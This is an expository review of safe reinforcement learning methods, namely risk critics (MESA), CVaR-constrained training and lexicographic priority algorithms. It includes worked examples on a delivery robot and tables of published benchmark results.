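Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, define the critic for tasks in which a violation ends the episode. For a state s and action a, it estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, Q_risk(s, a). The training data are recorded steps, each with the error indicator e of the current state and the next state s′. For each step, the algorithm calculates a target

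y = e + γ_risk · (1 − e) · Q_risk(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. It then changes the network's parameters to reduce the squared error (Q_risk(s, a) − y)². In an error state the target is 1, and the factor 1 − e removes everything after it.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a kerb, where driving on leads to a collision in the next step with probability 0.3 and is otherwise harmless. With γ_risk = 0.8, the critic's estimate for driving on is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the robot always drives on, the estimates one, two, three and four steps before the kerb are about 0.19, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.098.

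MESA uses these estimates in the same way as an earlier method, Recovery RL. The agent has a task policy that maximises reward and a recovery policy that minimises Q_risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it if its Q_risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. With ε = 0.1, the delivery robot's task policy still has control four steps before the kerb and loses it one step later.

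Because discounting understates the risk of late errors, a threshold of 0.1 does not limit the risk over a whole run to 0.1. With γ_risk = 0.8, a violation certain to happen in 11 steps has an estimated risk of 0.086, which is below the threshold, so the agent may continue towards it. This is harmless if ten steps are enough to avoid the violation, but a heavy vehicle may need longer to stop. Luo and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 in four of their five tasks and 0.65 in the fifth, with thresholds of 0.1 or 0.3.

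The critic also needs violations in its training data. If e is 0 in every recorded step, an estimate of zero for all states and actions fits the data perfectly, and every action passes the test.

### Training the critic on other environments

MESA gets most of its examples of violations from other environments. A robot with a broken joint has to move differently from an intact one, but hitting its head on the floor is a violation for both. Records from robots with various broken joints could therefore help a robot with a new fault. The method has three phases:

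1. Pre-train the critic on recorded data from several training environments.
2. Adapt it with a few hundred updates on a small dataset from the new environment, and train the recovery policy.
3. Let the agent learn its task in the new environment under the threshold test, while both the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn.

The first phase uses model-agnostic meta-learning. For each training environment, the algorithm makes a trial update to the critic's parameters ψ using that environment's data, giving adapted parameters ψ′. It then changes the original ψ to reduce the errors that remain after the trial updates. The aim is for the critic to become accurate after very little adaptation, even if it is not accurate in any environment beforehand.

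Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks. The table gives the number of steps in each dataset, with the number of violations in brackets.

| Task | What counts as a violation | What differs between environments | Each training dataset | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle | Response to actions | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle | Response to actions | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
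| Cartpole | Dropping the pole or leaving the rail | Length of the pole | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | Head touches the ground | Joint without power | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | Torso touches the ground | Joint without power | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

There were 20 to 25 training datasets for each navigation task, 20 for Cartpole, four for HalfCheetah and three for Ant.

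The most informative comparisons are with Recovery RL trained only on data from the new environment and with a multi-task critic trained on all the data together without meta-learning. Luo and colleagues also tested an agent that ignored violations and two versions of CARL, an earlier method that plans with a learned model of the environment.

In the new environments, MESA reduced violations by up to half with similar task performance, averaged over five runs. The advantage was largest on HalfCheetah and Ant. On the navigation tasks, the multi-task critic did almost as well, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the safe routes being similar in every environment. CARL did best on the first navigation task but made little progress on the second. On HalfCheetah and Ant, CARL mostly avoided violations because it barely performed the task.

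These counts cover only the third phase. On HalfCheetah, the agent begins that phase with a dataset from the new environment that already contains 2,400 violations. The comparison with the multi-task critic is still fair because both use this dataset, but a real robot would have to hit its head to collect this data. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the data, or ten episodes, worked nearly as well, while an eighth gave worse results. They suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments for the training environments, but logs contain no data on faults that have never occurred.

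Pre-training can also make the critic too cautious. It initially estimates risk under the policies that collected the data, which were random or only partly trained, so it overestimates the risk of a competent policy. Luo and colleagues consider this desirable because the critic prevents violations at first and becomes less pessimistic as the agent learns.

### Telling the policy how close danger is

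An agent can also become permanently overcautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested a standard agent in *Island Navigation*, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. Early penalties affected the agent so strongly that it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its observations, the agent explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

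In most tasks nobody can supply this distance, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the next violation, or with a maximum value if none followed. The network learns from these labels to predict the probability of each number of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities as part of its observation. The probabilities contain more information than a risk critic's single number. With γ_risk = 0.8, a violation that is certain to occur in ten steps and a 13 per cent chance of one in the next step both have an estimate of about 0.11, though the policy should respond to them differently.

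Mani and colleagues added the network to four constrained algorithms and tested them on four tasks: turning a pen in a simulated hand without dropping it, driving in traffic, and two Safety Gym tasks. In all 16 combinations, average performance rose and the average number or rate of violations during training fell. The table shows the results for CPO.

| Task | Performance: CPO | With the network | Violations: CPO | With the network |
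|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (return, drops) | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving (success rate, total cost) | 0.09 | 0.47 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 (return, cost per step) | 6.3 | 11.6 | 0.0161 | 0.0149 |
| PointButton1 (return, cost per step) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.0164 | 0.0153 |

The gains in performance are larger than the gains in safety, especially on the Safety Gym tasks, where the cost per step fell by only about 7 per cent. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on the driving success rate of 0.47.

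The network starts with no information about danger, so the hand still dropped the pen thousands of times. Pretraining on another task can help. A network trained on PointButton1 and then fine-tuned on PointGoal1 reduced the cost sooner than one trained from scratch, with a similar final return. Giving the policy a single estimate of its current risk did not improve CPO. Mani and colleagues attribute this to CPO's own cost critic already containing that information.

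The method looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The paper gives the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid that state, but the network rates the entrance as safe because the danger is too many steps away. The labels also treat all violations as equally bad.

### The cost of the worst episodes

An average cost of 25, as in the Safety Gym budget, can include very bad episodes. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average as one with a cost of 500 in one episode out of twenty and 0 in the rest.

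Tail measures describe the episodes with the highest costs. For a fraction α, the value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α. Over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the CVaR is 25 for the first policy and 500 for the second. Over the worst 10 per cent, the first policy's CVaR is still 25, but the second's falls to 250 because half of its episodes in that group have zero cost.

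Some papers use α for the remaining fraction instead, so their CVaR at 0.9 is also an average over the worst 10 per cent.

VaR is at most 25 exactly when the probability that an episode costs more than 25 is at most α. The size of the excess does not matter. If the second policy's cost of 500 were 5,000 instead, its VaR over the worst 10 per cent of episodes would still be 0, but its CVaR would rise from 250 to 2,500.

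Algorithms usually calculate CVaR through an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[ max(C − u, 0) ] / α }

where C is the total cost of an episode. The minimum is reached when u equals VaR, so an algorithm can adjust u during training without sorting all possible episodes by cost.

When costs are never negative, CVaR lies between the average cost and the average cost divided by α. Limiting the average cost to 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 over the worst 10 per cent of episodes (α = 0.1), without a tail measure in training. This limit may be much stricter than necessary, since a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode also has a CVaR of 25.

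### When CVaR only rescales the risk limit

If a single error indicator ends the episode, the total cost is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If ρ is at least α, all of the worst episodes contain an error and CVaR is 1. If ρ is smaller, a fraction ρ/α of them do. Therefore

CVaR_α = min(1, ρ/α).

For any κ below 1, limiting CVaR to κ is the same as limiting ρ to ακ. In the tank problem, a limit of 0.5 on CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of runs would permit the same controllers as the risk limit of 0.1. The same applies to the violations in MESA. A CVaR limit can differ from a risk limit only when an episode can contain several violations or when some violations are worse than others.

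Even with CVaR, the choice of α matters. Suppose one robot causes a scratch with cost 1 in every tenth episode, and another causes an injury with cost 100 in one episode out of a thousand. Both have an average cost of 0.1 and a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10 per cent of episodes. The second robot looks worse only over a smaller fraction. Over the worst 1 per cent, its CVaR is 10, while the first robot's is still 1. A designer worried about an accident that happens once in a thousand episodes therefore has to choose α so that CVaR covers only a small fraction of the worst episodes.

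### Training with a CVaR constraint

WCSAC, an algorithm published in 2021, calculates CVaR from the mean and variance of the cost, as if costs followed a normal distribution. For the policy with a cost of 500 in one episode out of twenty, the standard deviation is about 109. The normal formula then gives a CVaR of about 250 over the worst 5 per cent, half the true value.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, avoid this assumption. Their algorithm, VIA, works as follows:

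1. At the start of each episode, the agent receives an allowance equal to u, the current estimate of VaR. After a step with cost c, the allowance changes from x to (x − c)/γ. It is part of the state, so the policy can take past costs into account.
2. A critic predicts a range of quantiles of the future cost of an action and averages those that are at least as large as the allowance. The policy maximises reward minus λ times this average.
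3. After every 70 episodes, u rises if more than a fraction α of them cost at least u, and falls if fewer did.
4. The multiplier λ rises if u plus the average episode cost exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise.

The last step only approximates the CVaR constraint. For the policy with a cost of 500 in one episode out of twenty and α = 0.1, u settles near 0, so the sum is about 25. If the limit were 30, λ would fall even though the true CVaR is 250.

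In the experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counted as a collision and ended the episode. The CVaR limit was 10, measured over the worst 10 per cent of episodes. All methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, and each had five training runs.

| Method | Constraint | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
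|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Average | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA had the fewest collisions, but RCPO, which constrains only the average, had fewer than the other two CVaR methods. The difference between VIA and RCPO is smaller than the standard deviation of either (4.9 percentage points). He and colleagues do not report the CVaR of the trained policies, so the table does not show which of them met the limit.

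A cleaner test varies α within VIA. When VIA used the average over the worst 90 per cent of episodes, which is close to the ordinary average, 12 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. The collision rate fell to 10 per cent with the worst half and 1.7 per cent with the worst tenth. On a real robot, VIA succeeded in 90 per cent of 500 trials and collided in 8 per cent.

### Comparing average, probability and tail limits

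Recent comparisons do not settle which kind of limit works best, because the methods often differ in other ways too. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) compares a planner that limits CVaR with a chance-constrained planner, which limits the probability of failure. In an object-insertion task, the CVaR planner succeeded when it averaged over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes or less, but failed when it averaged over the worst half. The chance-constrained planner also failed, but it used a single best estimate of the unknown quantities instead of a range.

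The most detailed evidence comes from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, who measured the worst 10 per cent of episodes for five algorithms with average-cost constraints. They tested each trained policy in 100 episodes, with a budget of 25. These are the results on PointGoal1:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
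| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the budget on average, and the cost of its worst episodes was still more than five times the budget. On two harder navigation tasks, CVaR was between 10 and 18 times the budget.

Constraining the tail during training did not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger types of constraint, two of which used tail estimates, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed far above 25.

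On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the tail was much easier to control. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm OQ-SAC, which adapts the method of *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), kept CVaR within the budget in every training run on three of four tasks. When they replaced its tail penalty with a penalty on the average cost, it still did so on both tasks they tried, and on one of them, a hopping robot, the return rose from 877 to 1,246. SAC-Lagrangian also met the tail limit on two tasks when they lowered its average budget from 25 to 10 or 5, though they tried this in only one training run per setting.

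Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled on tasks where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every test episode on one running task, but in only 7 per cent of episodes on PointButton1. They stress that this is a correlation. At least one method controlled the tail on every running task, but none did on any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

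Their results favour measuring the tail even when training constrains only the average, but this is not yet routine. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for example, constrains CVaR in training, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark tables report average costs.

However, measuring the tail takes many episodes. With 100 test episodes, CVaR over the worst 10 per cent averages only ten episodes, and a sample of that size will miss a one-in-a-thousand accident nine times out of ten. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to get more out of the available data by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the highest costs and constraining an extreme quantile. Such a model can extrapolate from bad episodes to somewhat worse ones, but it cannot predict an accident whose cause is absent from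 the data.

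## Safety first, task second: the lexicographic algorithms of Skalse and colleagues

A designer who limits cost or risk must choose a number for the limit, often before knowing how safe the agent can become. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for using a priority order instead. For the delivery robot, such an order selected policy C, the safest of the four, without a numerical limit.

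Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms that learn such policies. One filters the available actions, and the other adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps. Both take any number of rewards in order of priority. Because they maximise each reward, an error indicator e becomes a safety reward of −e.

### Filtering actions by priority

The value-based family keeps a separate Q-function for each reward. With two rewards, Q₁(s, a) estimates the future safety reward after action a in state s, and Q₂(s, a) estimates the future task reward. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

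1. Find the highest Q₁ in the current state and keep every action whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of it.
2. Find the highest Q₂ among the remaining actions and keep those whose Q₂ is within τ of it.
3. Pick at random from what is left.

With a small probability ε, the agent skips these steps and picks at random from all the actions, so that it keeps learning about each action.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a kerb and can take one of three actions. If a run ends at the first collision, Q₁ is the negative of the estimated collision risk.

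| Action | Q₁ (safety) | Q₂ (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross directly | −0.100 | 8 |
| Use the lights | −0.020 | 6 |
| Take the footbridge | −0.015 | 3 |

With τ = 0.01, an action needs a Q₁ of at least −0.025 to pass the safety filter, which rules out the direct crossing. The lights have a higher Q₂ than the footbridge, so the robot uses the lights. With τ = 0.001, only the footbridge passes. With τ = 0.1, all three actions pass and the robot crosses directly.

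The filter also affects learning. After a move from s to s′ with task reward r₂, the agent updates

Q₂(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q₂(s, a) + α·( r₂ + γ·max Q₂(s′, a′) )

where the maximum covers only the actions a′ that pass the safety filter in s′. Suppose the robot has just arrived at the kerb, without any reward, from a state where its estimate was Q₂ = 5. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the new estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.2. Ordinary Q-learning would use the 8 from crossing directly and arrive at 6.1, although the robot is not going to cross directly.

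No reward ranks above safety, so the update for Q₁ uses the best Q₁ among all actions. At the kerb this is −0.015, the value of the footbridge, although the robot will use the lights, whose value is −0.020. The estimate therefore assumes a safer policy than the one the robot follows. Geibel and Wysotzki avoided this mismatch by using the same next action in both updates. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, the designer can avoid it with SARSA, an update rule that uses the action the agent takes next. The mismatch also disappears if τ is so small that only actions tied for the best Q₁ pass.

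### The convergence theorem and ties

Skalse and colleagues prove that the value-based algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, one that is best under the strict priority order. The theorem has five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the run.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, while the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
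- The tolerance τ is above zero but below the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions in the same state, for every reward.

The third condition matters to a designer who wants to count late errors in full. A 16-step tank run always ends, so its risk needs no discount. A robot that can wait at its depot forever does not meet the condition unless the designer discounts the risk.

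The fourth condition rules out safe training, because the agent has to keep trying the dangerous actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that only the final learned policy is meant to be safe. In their experiments, value-based agents acted at random in 5 per cent of steps. A robot that did the same would cross directly about once in 60 visits to the kerb.

Taken literally, the condition on τ defeats the purpose of the theorem. If two actions have the same Q-value, the smallest difference is zero and no tolerance qualifies. Ties are common with error indicators, since every direction from an empty square may carry a risk of exactly 0. Under a strict order, the task reward affects the choice only when actions tie on safety. Without ties, a tolerance below the smallest difference would leave one action in each state, and the agent would never use Q₂ to choose.

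The proof only requires the filter to keep exactly the best actions after enough learning. This requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between actions that do not tie. The estimates for tied actions converge to the same number, so they eventually differ by less than τ, while the estimates for worse actions stay more than τ below the best. Skalse and colleagues probably meant this condition, since they discuss tied actions elsewhere in the paper.

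Even so, Skalse and colleagues concede that a designer generally can't know the smallest difference before training. At the kerb, the difference in Q₁ between the lights and the footbridge is 0.005. A tolerance of 0.01 is too large for the theorem, and a tolerance below 0.005 makes the robot take the footbridge. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such small tolerances confine the method to a strict order, so it can't choose a slightly less safe but much more useful action.

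A designer could start with a larger tolerance and let it shrink towards zero. But if it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the filter removes good actions. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.02, but their current estimates are 0.0203 and 0.0198. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the agent discards the first action, even if it is far better for the task. Skalse and colleagues expect that shrinking the tolerance very slowly will work in practice, but they do not prove it.

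### What a larger tolerance guarantees

For a tolerance of any size, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. Compared with a lexicographically optimal policy, the agent's eventual loss of safety reward is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

and the same bound applies to the task reward. The division by 1 − γ is there because the agent may give up τ again at every step. The bound cannot be tightened in general. In a model with one state and two actions, where one action earns τ at every step and the other earns nothing, an agent that always takes the worse action loses exactly this amount.

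With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. If the safety reward is minus the probability of an error, every policy scores between −1 and 0, so every policy meets the bound. Limiting the added risk to 0.01 would require a tolerance of 0.0001, and differences that small are hard to estimate. For an action with a risk of 0.01, it takes about a million simulated runs to bring the standard error down to 0.0001, and the agent needs such estimates for every state it visits.

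The bound also covers only the two highest priorities. A tolerance on safety can permit an action that a strict order would forbid. The agent may take this action because it does well on the second reward, and nothing limits how much it lowers the third. A designer who ranks a long list of requirements therefore has no guarantee for most of them unless the tolerance is small enough for the main theorem to apply.

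*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presents a related method, lists the choice of tolerances as a limitation, because tolerances are on the same scale as the Q-functions and that scale may be hard to estimate. In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the tolerance to between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the largest Q-value in the state.

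For error indicators, a proportional tolerance shrinks as the lowest attainable risk falls. Where that risk is 0.2, a 5 per cent tolerance allows an extra risk of 0.01. Where it is 0, the tolerance is also 0, and an action is allowed only if its estimated risk exactly equals the lowest estimate. Neural networks almost never produce exact ties, so in the safest states the choice of action may depend on tiny errors in the risk estimates when it should depend on the task reward.

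### Optimising two objectives at different speeds

The filter has to compare all the actions in a state, so it only works with discrete actions, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LPPG-RL*. A robot arm that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many actions to compare. The second family uses policy gradients to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly.

Let K₁(θ) be the safety objective and K₂(θ) the task objective. The agent first improves K₁ until it stops rising, and records the level k₁ it has reached. It then has to

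maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ.

This is a constrained problem like those with a cost budget, and the algorithm also uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. But the limit comes from the agent's own best result rather than from the designer.

The small tolerance τ is necessary for the multiplier to work. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, with K₁ = −x² and K₂ = x. The safest policy is x = 0, and with τ = 0 it is the only one permitted. No finite multiplier can hold the agent there, because K₁ is flat at x = 0 while K₂ is still rising. With τ = 0.01, the best permitted policy is x = 0.1, and a multiplier of 5 holds the agent there. With τ = 0.0001, the best permitted policy is x = 0.01, and the multiplier has to be 50. Skalse and colleagues let τ shrink during training, so in a case like this the required multiplier keeps growing.

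Solving the two problems one after the other would be correct but could be slow. Skalse and colleagues therefore update the policy for both objectives at once, with learning rates that shrink at different speeds. The safety updates use the learning rate β₁ and the task updates use β₂, which shrinks faster. The task updates thus become slow enough that the safety updates can be treated as already finished. The multiplier for the task problem changes more slowly still.

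With ∇ for the direction of steepest increase, the combined change in θ is

(β₁ + λβ₂)·∇K₁ + β₂·∇K₂.

Dividing by β₂ shows that, at any moment, the agent follows a penalty rule that gives safety the weight M = β₁/β₂ + λ. Safety takes priority because β₁/β₂ grows without limit.

This growth can be slow. For example, the rates β₁ = t^−0.7 and β₂ = t^−0.9 at step t are compatible with the paper's conditions, but their ratio, t^0.2, is only about 16 after a million steps. The delivery robot's safest policy, C, needs a weight above 125, so the multiplier would have to supply the remaining 109. In training runs of realistic length, the priority can therefore depend mostly on the multiplier, which may react late or overshoot, as it does with a cost budget.

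### What the policy-gradient theorem requires

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm finds an optimum for a single reward, its lexicographic version finds a lexicographic optimum for several. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) describes the condition similarly, saying it is enough that gradient descent can find optimal parameters for each objective separately.

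In one step of the proof, Skalse and colleagues argue that if gradient steps find the peak of each objective, they also find the peak of a weighted sum of the objectives. This is not true of functions in general. Two functions with one peak each can have a sum with two peaks, and gradient steps may then stop at the lower one. The argument works for the values of policies if all rewards have the same discount factor, because the weighted sum of the values is then the value of a weighted sum of the rewards, which an ordinary algorithm can optimise. But the theorem allows each reward its own discount factor, and there are good reasons to discount injuries less heavily than deliveries.

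The paper applies the theorem to two standard algorithms. For LA2C, which is based on A2C, the theorem guarantees a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. This guarantee is weak when safety is the first priority. A robot may have learned to brake late, and every slightly different way of braking may be worse, even though driving slowly throughout would be much safer. The algorithm then records the risk of late braking as k₁ and begins optimizing for the task.

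LPPO, which is based on PPO, reaches a global optimum, but this result relies on a critic network that can represent the true Q-function of every policy. The remaining error is guaranteed to vanish only as the networks become infinitely wide. The networks in the experiments had 24 or 512 neurons per hidden layer, or no hidden layers.

All these theorems describe what happens after unlimited training, and they give no bound on the number of steps needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, which studies the special case of linear transition probabilities and rewards, notes that theory for several objectives has lagged behind theory for one.

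### Learning time with more rewards

In their first experiment, Skalse and colleagues measured how training time grows with the number of rewards. For each trial, they generated 30 random models with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and trained five lexicographic algorithms on them. They counted the episodes until the average reward per episode stabilized. This count grew more slowly than the number of rewards, so they conclude that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

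The result is encouraging for training effort, but a stable reward may still be the wrong one. The small number of actions also limits the effect of the extra rewards. In any one state, a reward influences the choice only if it removes at least one action. With four actions, at most three rewards can do this, so most rewards in a long list have no effect in that state. Lower-priority rewards could have more influence on a robot with hundreds of possible movements.

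### Cart, grid and intersection

The main experiment compared three lexicographic agents with three constrained methods in three environments, with ten runs per algorithm in each. LDQN is a value-based agent with a neural network, and LA2C and LPPO are the policy-gradient agents. Their competitors were:

- RCPO, which limits the average cost with a Lagrange multiplier
- AproPO, which looks for a policy whose average reward and cost both lie within given ranges
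- VaR_AC, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given level

In CartSafe, a cart earns more reward the higher it raises a pole, and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. In GridNav, an agent has to reach a goal quickly without entering unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. In Intersection, a car has to get through dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision.

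The cost limit was 10 in CartSafe, 5 in GridNav and 1 in Intersection. RCPO had to meet it on average and VaR_AC with a probability of at least 0.95, while AproPO also had a target range for the reward. The lexicographic agents had no limit and had to minimise the cost first. Skalse and colleagues report the results as training curves, which they summarise as follows.

| Algorithm | CartSafe | GridNav | Intersection |
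|---|---|---|---|
| LDQN | Quite safe, most reward of the safe agents | Safest, no reward | Collisions near random level |
| LA2C | Quite safe, low reward | Fairly safe, among the highest rewards | Collisions near random level, among the highest rewards |
| LPPO | Quite safe, low reward | Fairly safe, among the highest rewards | Collisions near random level |
| RCPO | Quite safe, less reward than LDQN | Fairly safe, low reward | Collisions near random level, among the highest rewards |
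| AproPO | Quite safe, less reward than LDQN | Unsafe, low reward | Collisions near random level |
| VaR_AC | Less safe | Fairly safe, fairly high reward | Collisions near random level |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms generally compare favourably with the constrained ones, but the agents had different goals. An RCPO agent with an average cost of 9 in CartSafe has done what the designer asked, so a lexicographic agent's cost of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that its algorithm is better.

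In CartSafe, an agent can earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region, so a lexicographically optimal policy would do this. None of the three lexicographic agents managed it reliably. LA2C and LPPO stayed inside the region but earned little. LDQN earned about as much as agents that ignored the cost, but visualisations of its learned policies show that it sometimes left the region. When Skalse and colleagues varied LDQN's tolerance in this environment from 0 to 1, its performance changed only gradually, so a slightly wrong setting would not have ruined its results. Optimising the objectives one after the other instead of together made only a modest difference to LA2C and LPPO.

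In GridNav, LDQN mostly stayed around its starting square. Skalse and colleagues count the missing reward as a failure, but by the strict order LDQN did better than LA2C and LPPO, because it had the lowest cost. With random moves, any route that passes an unsafe square carries some risk, so staying away from such squares may be the safest behaviour. If so, the agent followed the strict priority correctly, and the designer should have specified a different objective. Alternatively, the agent may have failed to learn an equally safe route to the goal. The proportional tolerance could have contributed to this, since it is close to zero when the cost is. The paper does not report the lowest attainable cost, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

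### Whether to fail gracefully

In Intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car that acts at random. The reward still rose during training, and LA2C and RCPO earned about as much as agents that ignored collisions. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully", meaning that they optimise the second objective if the first is too difficult.

For the policy-gradient agents, this follows from how the algorithm sets the limit k₁. If training hasn't reduced collisions below the random level by the time K₁ stops improving, the algorithm sets k₁ at that level. The agent then only has to avoid doing much worse while it learns to reach its destination. Similarly, if a value-based agent has learned no clear difference in danger between its actions, they all pass the safety filter and the agent chooses among them by task reward.

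A designer who puts safety first would probably not want this car. Under a strict order, the agent should turn to the task only once it can do nothing more for safety, and the experiment does not show that the random level was the lowest attainable. The algorithm cannot distinguish unavoidable danger from danger it has failed to learn about. Worse, the rising reward makes the training look successful. A limit on risk at least makes an infeasible problem visible. Geibel and Wysotzki's search, for example, reveals it before the agent starts to pursue the task.

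But a limit only helps if it is strict enough. RCPO's limit in Intersection was an average of one collision per episode. If an episode ends at the first collision, a car that crashes in every episode still meets this limit, so the limit may have given RCPO no incentive to avoid other cars.

Failing gracefully is more useful when the first priority is a preference that the agent can fail to satisfy without harm, such as a smooth ride. For safety, the designer could train with a priority order, without estimating the attainable risk, and then test the policy against an absolute limit before anyone uses it. A car with the collision rate of a random driver would fail this test whatever its reward. The designer still has to choose a limit, but can now do so knowing the risk the agent has achieved.

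### LPPO in a later comparison

Qiu and colleagues tested LPPO on a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The priorities, from highest to lowest, were to stay on the map, to avoid the obstacle and to reach the goal. After a million training steps, LPPO's average scores over ten runs were 100 for staying on the map and 740 for reaching the goal, but −20 for avoiding the obstacle, where a perfect score is 0, because it had learned to drive through the obstacle. In two versions with a second goal, it reached the higher-priority goal but again failed to avoid the obstacle.

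According to Qiu and colleagues, the score for avoiding the obstacle reached its target early in training, so reaching the goal became the main objective and the policy got stuck on a bad route. They blame LPPO's sensitivity to its multiplier settings. Since they propose a rival method, they may have tuned LPPO less carefully than its inventors would have. But if the priority order holds only with well-chosen multiplier settings, it loses much of its advantage over a fixed penalty.

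Their own method, LPPG-RL, uses no multipliers. It calculates a gradient for each objective, then considers only the update directions that do not, to a first approximation, reduce any higher-priority objective. Among these, it chooses the one closest to the lowest-priority gradient. If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 1), the update follows (0, 1), which improves the task and leaves safety unchanged. With this rule alone, the agent did not reliably avoid the obstacle. It succeeded when each update also left out a random number of the lowest-priority objectives, so that the higher ones regularly received updates of their own.

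The complete method scored 98 for staying on the map, 0 for avoiding the obstacle and 427 for reaching the goal. Qiu and colleagues count this as success on all three tasks and attribute the missing two points to random exploration. But a strict lexicographic comparison of the average scores would rank LPPO higher, even though it drives through the obstacle, because it scored 100 for staying on the map, the highest priority. The complete method ranks above LPPO, as it should, only if 98 is treated as good enough.

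## Thresholds and slack in a priority ordering

A designer who accepts 98 points out of 100 on the first priority has given up the strict order. A good reason to do so is that under a strict order any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs any gain on the task. If the delivery robot can also stay at its depot, with value 0 and risk 0, staying there ranks above policy C, which delivers parcels at a risk of 0.01. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call such orders too rigid because they rule out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving.

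### A level beyond which safety stops counting

In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed an order in which an objective stops counting once it reaches a set level. Before comparing two policies, the designer replaces each value vᵢ, except that of the last objective, with

min(vᵢ, bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the threshold for objective i. Suppose the safety value is −ρ and its threshold is −0.06. Policies B and C, with risks of 0.05 and 0.01, then both count as −0.06, and so does staying at the depot. B wins because it has the highest task value of the three. A and D keep their safety values of −0.20 and −0.12, so they lose whatever their task value.

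A risk limit of 0.06 would give the same answer. The two rules differ when no policy meets the limit. For example, with only the original four policies and a limit of 0.005, the thresholded order still selects C, the safest.

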